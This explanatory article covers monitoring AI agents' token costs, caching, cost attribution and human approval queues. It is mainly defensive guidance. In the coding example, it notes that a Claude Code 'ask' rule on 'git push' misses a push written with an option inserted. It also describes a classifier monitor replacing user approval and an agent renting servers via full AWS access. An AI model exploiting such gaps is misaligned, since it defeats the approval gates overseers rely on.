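# Monitoring and anomaly detection for AI agent resource use and human oversight queues

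## What AI agents consume and where people must approve their work

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until it stops. The agent uses computing power and money. Some of its actions and much of its output must also wait for a person's approval. Companies that run agents therefore need to monitor both what each agent uses and how long its requests wait for review.

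Resource use and human approval can both go wrong without anyone noticing. An agent may repeat a fruitless step for hours at full price, or stop to ask permission at six in the evening and sit idle until morning. Anomaly detection compares new measurements with a baseline, the range of values a signal normally takes, and flags those that are unlikely given that baseline. An unlikely value does not always indicate a fault, since an agent uses more compute to fix a hard bug than an easy one.

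### A coding agent fixes a test

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of customer traffic by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A coding agent is therefore a fair example. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* follows the company's coding agent, Claude Code, through five calls to the model as it works on a developer's request to fix the failing test in utils.test.ts.

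Claude Code first assembles a request from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the project's notes and the developer's sentence. All of this text is called the context. The model reads it as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Providers usually bill by the token, counting both the input tokens the model reads and the output tokens it writes, including reasoning that the developer may never see.

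The model's first reply is a tool call, a structured request to do something outside the model, in this case to read the test file. Claude Code opens the file, appends its contents to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The next three replies are tool calls to read the source file under test, edit it and run the tests. The tests pass, and the fifth reply is a short summary with no tool call, which ends the loop.

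Every one of those requests contains the whole conversation so far, because the model has nothing else to work from. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a similar task, gives representative sizes: 7,850 tokens of standing material before the developer types anything, 45 for an instruction, 1,600 for a test file, 2,400 for a source file, 400 for an edit and 1,200 for test output. With those sizes, and leaving out the few tokens of each tool call that only reads a file or runs a command, the five calls come to this:

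| Model call | New in the context | Input tokens | Of these, sent before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing material, instruction | 7,895 | 0 |
| 2 | Test file | 9,495 | 7,895 |
| 3 | Source file | 11,895 | 9,495 |
| 4 | Edit | 12,295 | 11,895 |
| 5 | Test output | 13,495 | 12,295 |
| Total | | 55,075 | 41,580 |

The context never exceeds about 13,500 tokens, yet the agent has sent the model 55,000. Longer tasks widen that gap.

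A session is the run from the first model call to the last, but product terminology is looser. Anthropic uses "session" for a whole Claude Code conversation, which may include several unrelated tasks. Its documents use "turn" both for one round trip to the model and for everything the agent does between two user messages. Anyone comparing figures per session or per turn has to check which sense each figure uses.

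If the cause had been harder to find, the agent might have started a sub-agent, a second agent that works on a delegated question in its own context and returns only an answer. In Anthropic's simulation, a sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420. This keeps the main context short, but someone monitoring only that context would see the 420 tokens and miss the 6,100 that the sub-agent read.

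Now the developer wants the fix in the team's shared repository. A push there is hard to undo once colleagues have copied it or it has triggered a deployment, so suppose the team requires a person to approve it first. In Claude Code, the team can do this with an "ask" rule. When the agent tries to run a command beginning with "git push", the program stops and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. This is an approval gate, a point where an agent must wait for a person's decision before acting. The rule matches the beginning of the command, so Anthropic warns that it does not catch the same push written with an option between "git" and "push".

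### Tokens, money, machine time and rented servers

At $3 per million input tokens, an illustrative autumn 2026 list price from teaching slides by UT Austin, the example's 55,075 input tokens would cost about 17 cents. The real figure is lower because of prompt caching. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can load the saved result of processing them and compute only what follows. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price to read from this cache and up to twice the input price to write to it. The input cost of the session is then

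cost = price × (write rate × new tokens + read rate × repeated tokens)

or $3 per million × (2 × 13,495 + 0.1 × 41,580), about 9 cents even at the highest write rate. The edit and the summary, some 800 output tokens at roughly five times the input price, add about a cent, and any reasoning adds more. OpenAI has a similar scheme. Its standard write rate is 1.25 times the input price, and its read rate is a tenth, or a twentieth on some recent models.

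Anthropic's cache expires after an hour for subscribers and, by default, after five minutes for customers who pay by the token. If an agent waits at an approval gate for longer than that, its whole context must be processed again on the next call, at ten times the cached price or more.

Ten cents to fix one test is a small cost, but most teams fix more than one a day. In a hypothetical example from the UT Austin slides, an agent reviews 1,000 code changes a day at 30,000 input tokens each, which costs $90 a day for input alone, before caching. Token use also varies widely by task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents used on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code across companies at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30.

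The same number of tokens can cost different amounts. Claude Code computes a dollar figure on the developer's machine from list prices, which may differ from the bill because of discounts and promotions. Subscribers on company plans have a usage allowance that renews over five-hour and weekly windows, and they see no dollar charge while they stay within it. For them, the first sign of a runaway agent is that a colleague has hit a usage limit.

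Token prices reflect processor time. The provider's hardware reads the input in one phase and then writes the output one token at a time, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs of the model. This is why output tokens cost more than input tokens. Tools also use machine time, which token counts leave out. For example, a test suite that runs for twenty minutes on the developer's own computer consumes no tokens until its results enter the context.

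An agent with access to a cloud account can also rent machines. InfoQ (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist network, and the agent rented servers for the job. Even a strict token budget does not limit these charges, which appear on the cloud bill. Cloud billing alerts lag about a day behind the spending.

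### Approving, reviewing and interrupting

An approval gate requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. A person can also review finished work, as when an agent leaves a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) for an engineer to accept or reject. Or a person can supervise the agent, letting it run but keeping the power to interrupt it. If nobody responds at an approval gate, the agent stops, whereas if nobody reviews finished work, the agent continues and the work piles up. If a supervisor is absent, nothing visible changes until something goes wrong.

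People move between these arrangements as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but an agent that runs longer on its own also gives people more to interrupt, and the figures don't measure whether users were watching during the other 91% of turns. Supervision is also connected to spending, since 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

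The same study estimated that 73% of tool calls by customers' agents had a person involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls sampled, were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A Claude model classified each call on its own, without seeing what the customer's staff did afterwards. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026.

The default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Users had been approving 97% of prompts, which raised doubts about how closely they read them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, some actions still go to a person, including any covered by an ask rule and deletions aimed at critical directories.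 If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Auto mode normally allows pushes to the repository the agent is working in, so the gate in the example exists only because the team wrote a rule for it.

More of the human work now comes at the end of the task. At the robotics company Nuro, agents in auto mode work overnight and engineers find finished pull requests in the morning.

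Escalation means sending an agent's action or output to a person for a decision, and a review queue is the set of items waiting for decisions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Each request should include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. AWS also uses "escalation" to mean passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer.

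### What server monitoring misses

Conventional monitoring of a web service tracks errors, response times and processor load, so it can miss an agent that is making no progress. Suppose the coding agent misreads the failing test and repeatedly edits the file, runs the tests, sees a failure, undoes the edit and tries a nearly identical one. Every model call returns successfully and on time, and the test command works correctly by reporting the failure. A server health dashboard shows no problem for as long as this loop continues.

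AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* says that relying on generic infrastructure metrics is a common mistake, because the total for all agents can hide a rise in one agent's consumption. It recommends tracking tokens per session, how often the agent calls tools, and how fast its memory grows instead. Even these metrics measure only effort, so a session that makes steady progress on a large task may look much like one that is stuck.

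A neglected approval is even harder to detect from the server's side, because the software is supposed to wait. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the company's hosting service for agents reports the status "HealthyBusy" while an approval task is pending. A request that arrived a minute ago can produce the same status as one forgotten since last week. If waiting for a reviewer blocks the agent's replies to health checks, the service ends the session after 15 minutes, so AWS advises running the wait separately. The status correctly shows that the program is running, but not whether a reviewer has opened the request, so the system has to record that separately.

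### Recording, detecting and enforcing

Recording a signal means storing a measurement, such as the tokens a session used or the time at which a reviewer answered. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code, normally ends each run with a message that gives its token use, estimated cost and number of round trips. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes two limits that a developer can set, one on round trips that use tools and one on dollars spent. Neither has a default value, so the toolkit records spending but does not limit it unless the developer sets a limit.

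Detecting an anomaly also requires comparing usage with the baseline. If small test fixes in a team's records usually take four to eight model calls, a session on its sixtieth call is worth checking. The agent may be stuck, or the bug may span a dozen files. After an alert, a person has to determine which, and the agent keeps using resources until then.

Enforcing a limit is dependable but crude, because it requires no baseline and no judgement about the cause. In the example, a limit of two tool-using round trips would have stopped the agent after it had read both files and used more than 17,000 input tokens, but before it edited anything. A looser limit would have let the agent make the fix, but would also let a stuck agent use more tokens before stopping it. AWS suggests slowing agents down gradually before shutting them off, so that useful work can continue.

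The same division into records, detection and enforcement applies to the review queue. A log of when each request arrived and when somebody answered it is a record. Noticing that a request has waited far longer than usual is detection. A timeout that blocks the action or passes the request to a second reviewer is enforcement. Without a timeout, the agent can wait indefinitely.

Records, detection and spending limits also differ in how quickly they have to work. A record can be useful a month later, when somebody works out what a project cost. AWS wants runaway agents detected within minutes. A spending limit has to take effect before the next model call. A cloud billing alert can take a day to arrive, and in that time a stuck agent that makes one call every ten seconds will make 8,640 calls.

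## How an agent's token use grows and varies

The five-call bug fix sent the model 55,000 input tokens in total, although its context never exceeded 13,500, because each call sent the earlier context again. In a run of a hundred calls, repeated text can make up 98% of the input. Anyone setting a baseline has to know how much of this growth is normal and how much two runs of the same task can differ when nothing is wrong.

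### Why input grows with the square of the calls

Suppose the initial prompt has P tokens and each call adds T tokens of replies and tool results to the history. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and so on. Over N calls the initial prompt goes out N times. The additions go out 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) times, which is N(N − 1)/2. So

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

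*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of attackers who exploit retained tool results, gives a formula for the input tokens used by an agent that keeps its full history and gets tool results of steady size. Over N calls, the total is NP + TN(N − 1)/2, where P is the length of the prompt and T is the number of tokens each call adds to the history. With P = 10,000 and T = 2,000, a run of 50 calls uses 500,000 + 1,225 × 2,000 = 2.95 million input tokens. A run of 100 calls uses 1,000,000 + 4,950 × 2,000 = 10.9 million, or 3.7 times as many. The resent history equals the resent prompt at 11 calls and makes up more than half of the total input in longer runs.

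*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* calls this growth exponential, which overstates it. With steady additions it is quadratic.

Additions to the context are rarely steady, and early ones add more to the total because the agent resends them on more calls. In the bug fix, additions averaged 1,400 tokens. With that average, the formula gives 53,475 input tokens, about 3% too few, because the agent read the two large files early and resent them on later calls. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule. If one stretch of a run adds g tokens to the context and n calls follow, that stretch adds g × n input tokens to those calls, on top of the tokens it uses itself. An agent that reads 20,000 tokens of files and then makes forty more calls sends 800,000 input tokens because of those files. If it read them just before its last call, they would add 20,000.

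Input per call therefore rises throughout a healthy run, so an alert on that figure alone will eventually fire on every long task. The increase from one call to the next is a better signal because it stays at 2,000 tokens in the example. A sudden jump usually means that a large file or log has entered the context, and every remaining call will include it again.

### What caching does to the bill

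With prompt caching the agent still sends its whole history, but pays less for the repeated part. Instead of the usual tenth of the input price, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a read price of a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2: $0.20 per million tokens, against $8 for ordinary input and $10 for writing to the five-minute cache. If every repeated token comes from the cache, the example costs this much in input:

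| Calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Cache reads alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $23.60 | $1.65 | $0.57 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $87.20 | $4.22 | $2.14 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $334.40 | $12.36 | $8.28 |

When the number of calls doubles, the cost of writing to the cache roughly doubles, because the agent writes each new token only once, while the cost of reading from it roughly quadruples. The two costs are about equal at 100 calls. Beyond that, reading makes up most of the total, and growth becomes close to quadratic again. Caching makes the total cost much lower and delays its steep growth.

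Real savings are smaller than the 95% in the table's middle row. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured cost reductions of 41% to 80% in 500 agent sessions on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caches can also fail without changing the number of tokens. Anthropic describes a prompt in which the developer puts the cache marker after a timestamp. Because the timestamp changes on every request, the provider writes a new cache entry each time and never reads an old one. On Fable 5.2, that makes the repeated text fifty times as expensive. Editing the tool definitions also clears the whole cache. A team can detect these failures from a rise in dollars per token, but only if it records both dollars and tokens.

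### Shortening the history

Many agents shorten a long history by dropping old tool results or having a model replace them with a summary, which is called compaction. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that if an agent limits its context to W tokens per call, total input over N calls is at most N × W, a bound that grows linearly with the number of calls. In the example, a limit of 50,000 tokens takes effect at call 21 and reduces the 100-call total from 10.9 million tokens to about 4.6 million.

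The measured effects of compaction range from large savings to higher costs. Without compaction, a coding agent in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) read about twice as many tokens per run. In *RevengeBench* (2026), where an agent works out the strategy of programs that play games, compaction kept the cost per step flat and cut the total by 11% to 22%. But in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, compaction raised the cost by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. It kept each prompt near three times the size of the first, instead of fourteen times, but the agent made an extra model call at every step to rewrite its memory. Those calls cancelled the savings on input tokens and more than doubled the output tokens.

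Compaction can also change how long an agent works. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), the small models used as many tokens with compaction as without it, because they continued tasks that they otherwise abandoned when the context window ran out. Each solved task cost 13% less. The additional calls are not always worthwhile. Under one compaction scheme in *Same Context, Different Agents*, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 calls or more, and none did without it.

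Compaction also loses information. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that an agent normally compacts a history that already contains earlier summaries, so each round can only discard more. Zhang and colleagues tested two providers' models on twelve tasks that depended on earlier results. The models completed ten and eleven tasks with compressed history, but only two each with deleted history. Keeping the full history raised the average session cost by 21% to 36%.

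On a monitoring chart, the context size of an agent that uses compaction repeatedly climbs and then drops sharply. These drops are normal, but a detector with a baseline from an agent without compaction would flag them all.

### Where a coding agent's tokens go

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, from April 2026, tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that check each fix. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three versions of Claude Sonnet. Each model attempted every problem four times in OpenHands, an agent program that resent the full history on each call. On average the agents used 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code.

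Input made up most of that. In a closer look at Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item at every stage of the work, in both tokens and dollars, even though an output token costs fifty times as much as a cached input token at Anthropic's list prices. However, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output from the model Kimi K3 made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the dollars when 96% of the input came from the cache. The split depends on the price list and on how well the cache works, so a team should check its own bill before deciding whether to trim its prompts.

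When the researchers ranked each model's four attempts at a problem by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive attempts contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. For the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats.

An agent may access the same files repeatedly because it is sensibly checking its work or because the code is messy, so repeated access doesn't always warrant an alarm. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran Claude Code on 33 tasks, each in a tidy and a messy version of the same repository. On the tidy code, the agent made 34% fewer return visits to files it had already edited and used 7% fewer input tokens, with almost the same success rate. Both researchers work for SonarSource, whose code analyser defined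 "tidy".

People's estimates of a task's difficulty are a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Experts estimated how long each SWE-bench problem would take an engineer, and the rank correlation between those estimates and token use was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The choice of model mattered more. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked in much the same order on the 230 problems that all eight solved. Models also differed in how much their token use rose when they got stuck. On the 100 problems that none solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.

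### How much reruns differ

In that study, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. Later papers often cite the study's most extreme figure, a 30-fold difference in tokens between two runs of the same task.

Trivedi and Schmitt ran each task ten times on each version of the code, and the run with the most input typically used 2.5 times as much as the run with the least. In the group of runs with the widest range, use varied from 1.8 million to 14.3 million tokens. Smékal repeated each setting fifteen times and found a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34, which can't be compared directly with a ratio of highest to lowest. It means that if a run typically costs $1, about two thirds of reruns cost between 75 cents and $1.34.

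The three results are closer than they look, because the gap between the highest and lowest cost widens with more runs. If the logarithm of cost follows a bell curve with Smékal's spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much. These ratios nearly match the other two studies, though partly by luck, since the models and tasks were different. But a 30-fold gap is far outside any such curve, so a few runs must go wrong in some other way. Detectors for token use have to handle this long tail.

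Smékal also found that the spread in dollars grows almost in proportion to the average cost. Limits on normal variation should therefore be ratios, because a fixed margin of, say, 50 cents would be too tight for expensive tasks and too loose for cheap ones.

Token use is much steadier in some kinds of work, such as code review. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), agents reviewed some pull requests several times. After accounting for the study's other measures, differences between pull requests made up over 94% of the remaining variation for two of the three models, and about 70% for the third. The rest lay between reruns of the same pull request. For the first two models, one past review therefore predicts the token use of another review of the same pull request quite well, which is not true of bug fixes.

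### Predicting the cost of a task

A forecast for the task at hand would be a better baseline than an average over past tasks. The simplest way to get one is to ask the agent. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, agents inspected the code and estimated their token use before starting. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model guessed too low. For two older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task. Ouyang and colleagues asked models for a range that should contain the true total 90% of the time, and the ranges contained it 52.7% of the time.

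In August 2026, Smékal improved cost predictions by using a trial run. The study covered five SWE-bench tasks, with twelve descriptions of each, three effort settings (which control how much the model reasons) and fifteen repeats, for a total of 2,700 runs. Smékal trained a simple predictor on four of the tasks to estimate how much each combination of description and effort costs relative to the others. For the fifth task, the predictor needed only the overall cost level. Without any run of that task, its median error was 161%. One probe run at low effort, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten probes cut it to 25%. A budget meant to cover nine out of ten settings still had to be 1.9 times the predicted cost after one probe, and 1.7 times after ten.

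Average cost rose from 12 cents a run at low effort to 56 cents at maximum effort. Reducing the task description to a bare user story added about 30% on average, but the effect ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another. These results come from one model on five tasks, four of which it solved at least 98% of the time. They therefore provide little evidence about failed runs, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

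A forecast can also improve during the run. TokenCast, the predictor that Ouyang and colleagues trained on recorded runs, updates its estimate after each call, using evidence such as the latest input size and the number of calls without progress. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, its average error was 144,000 tokens at the start and 80,000 in the updates during the run. TokenCast needs examples of the kind of task it is forecasting. On an unfamiliar kind, its updated forecasts were 47% less accurate than the models' own estimates, but after 20 tasks of that kind they were 15% more accurate.

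### Tokens by stage of the work

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, broke down security agents' token use by activity. Their 200 traces, published in October 2026, come from four agents that searched real C and C++ programs for a flaw and tried to build an input that triggers it. Each agent did the same ten tasks alone and with each of four cost-saving tools. Finding and understanding code took 43.1% of the tokens. Reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took 17.3%, and the rest went to work such as building inputs, running them and setting up the environment.

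These shares depend on how the tokens are labelled. Lu and colleagues revised their labelling rules after a model-assisted check found that some reasoning was being counted as general code reading, and the share for understanding code fell from 55.8% to 43.1%. The shares also differed among three agents that all used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Code reading took 60.3% of the tokens in EnIGMA and 39.7% in OpenCode, while reasoning about the flaw was the largest item in Cybench. Without any cost-saving tool, the ten tasks cost $8.58 with OpenCode and $49.34 with Cybench, so the program around the model can affect cost as much as the model does.

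In 38 traces the agent never saw the result of running a candidate input, and all 38 failed. A security agent that has used most of its usual tokens without testing anything is therefore worth checking, as this could be an early sign of failure. Lu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their data can't show how much the stage shares vary from run to run.

### What a baseline has to hold fixed

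A useful baseline compares a session with others at the same stage that share its task type, model, effort setting, agent program and compaction settings. By Smékal's averages, a low-effort run that went wrong and cost three times its usual amount would come to 35 cents, which is less than an ordinary run at maximum effort. It would look cheap in a baseline that mixed the two settings. Stage matters because the formula gives a context of exactly 108,000 tokens for the example agent's fiftieth call, but a context that large would be alarming on its fifth.

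Splitting sessions by task type, model and effort setting can leave too few in each group. A team with 1,000 recorded sessions, five task types, three models and three effort settings has an average of about 22 sessions per group, and fewer for rare tasks. One compromise, suggested by Smékal's predictor, is to estimate the effect of effort from all tasks together and use a few runs of each task to set that task's baseline token use.

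These numbers will go out of date. The newest models in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but newer models are now available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model can work for days and coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, each with its own growing context. None of these studies measured runs on that scale. Old records are also a weak guide to a new model. When Ouyang and colleagues applied their predictor to a model it had not seen, its forecasts for single calls were slightly worse than guessing that model's median. Data from 20 tasks on the new model made the forecasts 5% better than the median, so a team that switches models should rerun some familiar tasks before it relies on its old thresholds.

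## Recording consumption and assigning it to the right agent

A team can compare sessions by model, task and stage only if it recorded those details at the time of each call. It can't recover them from the provider's bill, because the bill lists charges by account or key, and one key may serve dozens of agents.

### From one model call to the invoice

In the fifth call of the bug fix, the model writes its closing summary. The provider's reply includes the call's token counts, which are 13,495 input tokens (12,295 from the cache and 1,200 new) and about 400 output tokens. The program around the model copies these counts into a trace, a record of the operations in a run and which operation started which. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, calls the record of a single operation a span.

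Monitoring software then looks up the model in a price table and calculates

cost = uncached input × input price + cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price + output × output price + tool fees

The illustrative prices are $3 per million input tokens, a tenth of that for cache reads, twice that for cache writes and five times that for output. This call therefore costs 0.37 cents for cache reads, 0.72 for cache writes and 0.60 for output, a total of 1.69 cents. The software adds that amount to running totals for the session, agent, task and user. Systems that reserve money before a call also need this figure to release the unspent amount. If a network fault delivers the same record twice, the software uses the reply's unique ID to discard the copy.

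The last step is to compare the totals with the invoice. It helps to compare tokens before dollars. If the provider's statement contains more tokens than the team's records, some calls went unrecorded. If the tokens match but the dollars don't, the price table is out of date or a discount applies. Silva explains in *Making agentic token costs visible in production* that the monitoring company Datadog supports this comparison with one product that estimates the cost of each call from public prices and another that shows actual billing data.

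*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of agents that overspent, identifies a limit of reconciliation. Customer-side cost tools rely on the provider's usage figures without checking them. The invoice comes from the same provider, so comparing it with the customer's records can reveal lost records and wrong prices, but not a miscount by the provider.

### What each record should contain

The table lists a minimal record for one model call. Its last column follows *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of standard field names for generative AI.

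| Field | Why it is needed | Standard field |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Places the call within the session and the billing period | Start and end of the span |
| Session | Groups the calls of one run | Conversation ID, when available |
| Agent | Shows which agent made the call | Agent ID, name and version |
| Parent agent | Links a sub-agent to the agent that started it | None |
| Task | Joins retries and sub-agents that serve one request | None |
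| User | Shows who asked for the work | None |
| Model | Selects the price | Model requested and model that replied |
| Uncached input | Costs the full input price | Total input minus cache reads and writes |
| Cached input | Has separate prices for reads and writes | One field for each |
| Output | Usually costs the most per token | Total output |
| Reasoning tokens | Explains output that nobody can see | Reasoning tokens, already included in output |
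| Tool cost | Covers paid searches, databases and machines | None |
| Price version | Allows a later recalculation | None |
| Outcome | Separates useful spending from waste | Errors, stop reasons and evaluation scores |

The record holds token counts as well as dollars because either can change without the other. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, an August 2026 survey of research on agent costs, formalise this separation. They give each event in a run a cost vector

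C(e) = (r, m, ρ)

where r is the resources used, m is the money they cost and ρ is the risk. The cost of a run is the sum of these vectors over its events. The survey ties m to a particular model version, pricing date and set of billing rules. A team that stored only "$0.0169" could not work out what the same call would cost after a price change, whereas one that stored the counts could.

The third component, risk, covers harm that does not appear on a bill. Deleting a database may take fifty tokens, while reading its documentation may take fifty thousand. This is why Liu and Li treat the three components as independent. But risk is much harder to quantify than tokens, and adding up risks assumes that the combined harm of two actions equals the sum of their separate harms. In practice, a team might record only whether an action was reversible.

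### What the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out

The standard is useful for tracking tokens but has no field for cost, so vendors add their own. The *Span attribute inventory* from Coralogix, another monitoring company, has separate dollar fields for the prompt, the response, cache reads and cache writes. It also merges the different names that tools use for cached tokens.

The standard has one field for cache writes, but Anthropic charges more to write to its one-hour cache than to its five-minute cache. A team that uses both has to record which cache each call wrote to. It should also price each call by the model that replied, since a gateway or provider may substitute a different model for the one requested.

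The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of August 21. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells software built around the conventions, still advises users to track versions.

Some of the fields needed for pricing are recent additions to OpenTelemetry's conventions. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists cached tokens as an addition in version 1.40 and reasoning tokens in 1.41. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old output by default, so a team that updates its library may still lack the new fields until it opts in to the new output.

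The resulting errors can be large. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the input for the 100-call run in the previous section cost $4.22 with caching. If the monitoring software has only the total of 10.9 million input tokens and applies the full price of $8 per million, it reports $87.20, about 21 times the actual cost. The software can also undercount usage, because some providers report cached and uncached input separately and it has to add them. If it records only the uncached part, it omits up to 98% of that run's input tokens.

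A team also needs to count the cost of cached input. Liu and Li cite a study called TraceLab in which text read from the cache made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost.

### Assigning a sub-agent's cost to its task

Suppose a lead agent on a cheap model gives a hard bug to three sub-agents on a more expensive one. The amounts here are hypothetical:

| Agent | Parent | Own cost | Cost including sub-agents |
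|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | None | $0.06 | $3.66 |
| Code reader | Lead | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Log reader | Lead | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Test writer | Lead | $1.50 | $1.50 |

All four agents' records have the same task ID, and the sub-agents' records also have the lead's ID as their parent. The software can then calculate, for any agent,

total cost = own cost + the total cost of each sub-agent it started

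The rule works at any depth, because a sub-agent's total already includes any agents it started. A chart of each agent's own costs would rank the lead lowest of the four, at under 2% of the task's cost, even though the lead decided to start the other three. If the lead started six sub-agents instead of three, each might look normal, and only the lead's total would show the change.

The task cost $3.66, which is the sum of the third column. Adding up the fourth column gives $7.26, because it counts every sub-agent twice. With another level of sub-agents, the same mistake would count the lowest level three times.

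This happens in real monitoring tools. In *When agent trace metrics lie*, a developer named Vladimir describes getting token counts double the true figure while building a tool to compare traces, because the software added up every span, including wrappers that already contained the totals of the spans below them. Langfuse, a monitoring platform, had a related problem with Microsoft's Agent Framework. The framework put a model name on the span that started an agent, and Langfuse treated any span with a model name as a model call, so it inferred token counts for that wrapper span and added them to the counts from the real calls.

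Software cannot reliably detect the error from the amounts. In Vladimir's example, a parent span has a cost of $0.05 and its two children have costs of $0.02 and $0.03. The $0.05 could be the children's subtotal or the cost of a separate call that the parent made.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording token counts on both the span for a whole agent and the spans for single calls, but Vladimir found no rule on whether the agent's count includes the calls below it. The safest approach is to store on each span only the tokens it used itself and calculate totals when needed. A team can test its setup by running one task with a known number of calls and checking that the total matches the tokens those calls used.

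A trace records the parent identifier of each span, so software can often use it to reconstruct which agent started which. This fails if a sub-agent runs in another process without receiving the identifiers. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces to save storage, which is acceptable for studying response times but not for calculating total cost, because the total must include every call.

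Monitoring tools may not be able to read identifiers that developers invent themselves. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from the open-source website system Drupal, describes custom labels for parent and thread that every dashboard has to decode separately. One update introduced a label that no existing tool could read.

### Measuring in the code, at a gateway or at the provider

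The agent's own code is the best place to record the task and the parent agent, because both are available there. A gateway, which is a server that passes model calls on to providers, can measure many agents without changes to each one. The provider has the most complete count of what it will charge for.

| Place | What it can record | Delay | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | Tokens, tools, task and parent agent | Seconds after each reply | Programs without the recording library |
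| Gateway | Tokens, model, key and any labels the agent sends | Seconds after each reply | Calls made directly to a provider, local tools, rented servers |
| Provider | All usage on the account, by key or project | Seconds for usage reports, a day or more for some cloud bills | Other accounts and providers, and usually the task |

Code-level recording depends on every developer implementing it, and even widely used agents may omit some data. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, notes that Claude Code fills in many of the standard fields, including the session and model, but not the agent's name or token usage. Users have to convert the data to fit the standard.

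A gateway is harder to bypass if it alone holds the provider's key, since an agent then has no other way to call that model. It still can't measure a call made with an employee's personal key or a test suite that runs for an hour on a rented machine. Most teams with more than a few agents will want to measure in the code to assign costs and at the gateway to catch calls that the code missed, then check both against the provider's figures each month.

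### How late cloud costs appear

Cloud charges arrive much later than token counts. AWS updates the data in its cost-viewing tool at least once every 24 hours, according to *Enabling Cost Explorer*. Its anomaly detector runs on the same data about three times a day, so AWS warns that it can take up to 24 hours to detect unusual usage. A new monitor may take 24 hours to start detecting anomalies. If an agent rents ten servers at $5 an hour each, it can spend $1,200 in a day before the first alert.

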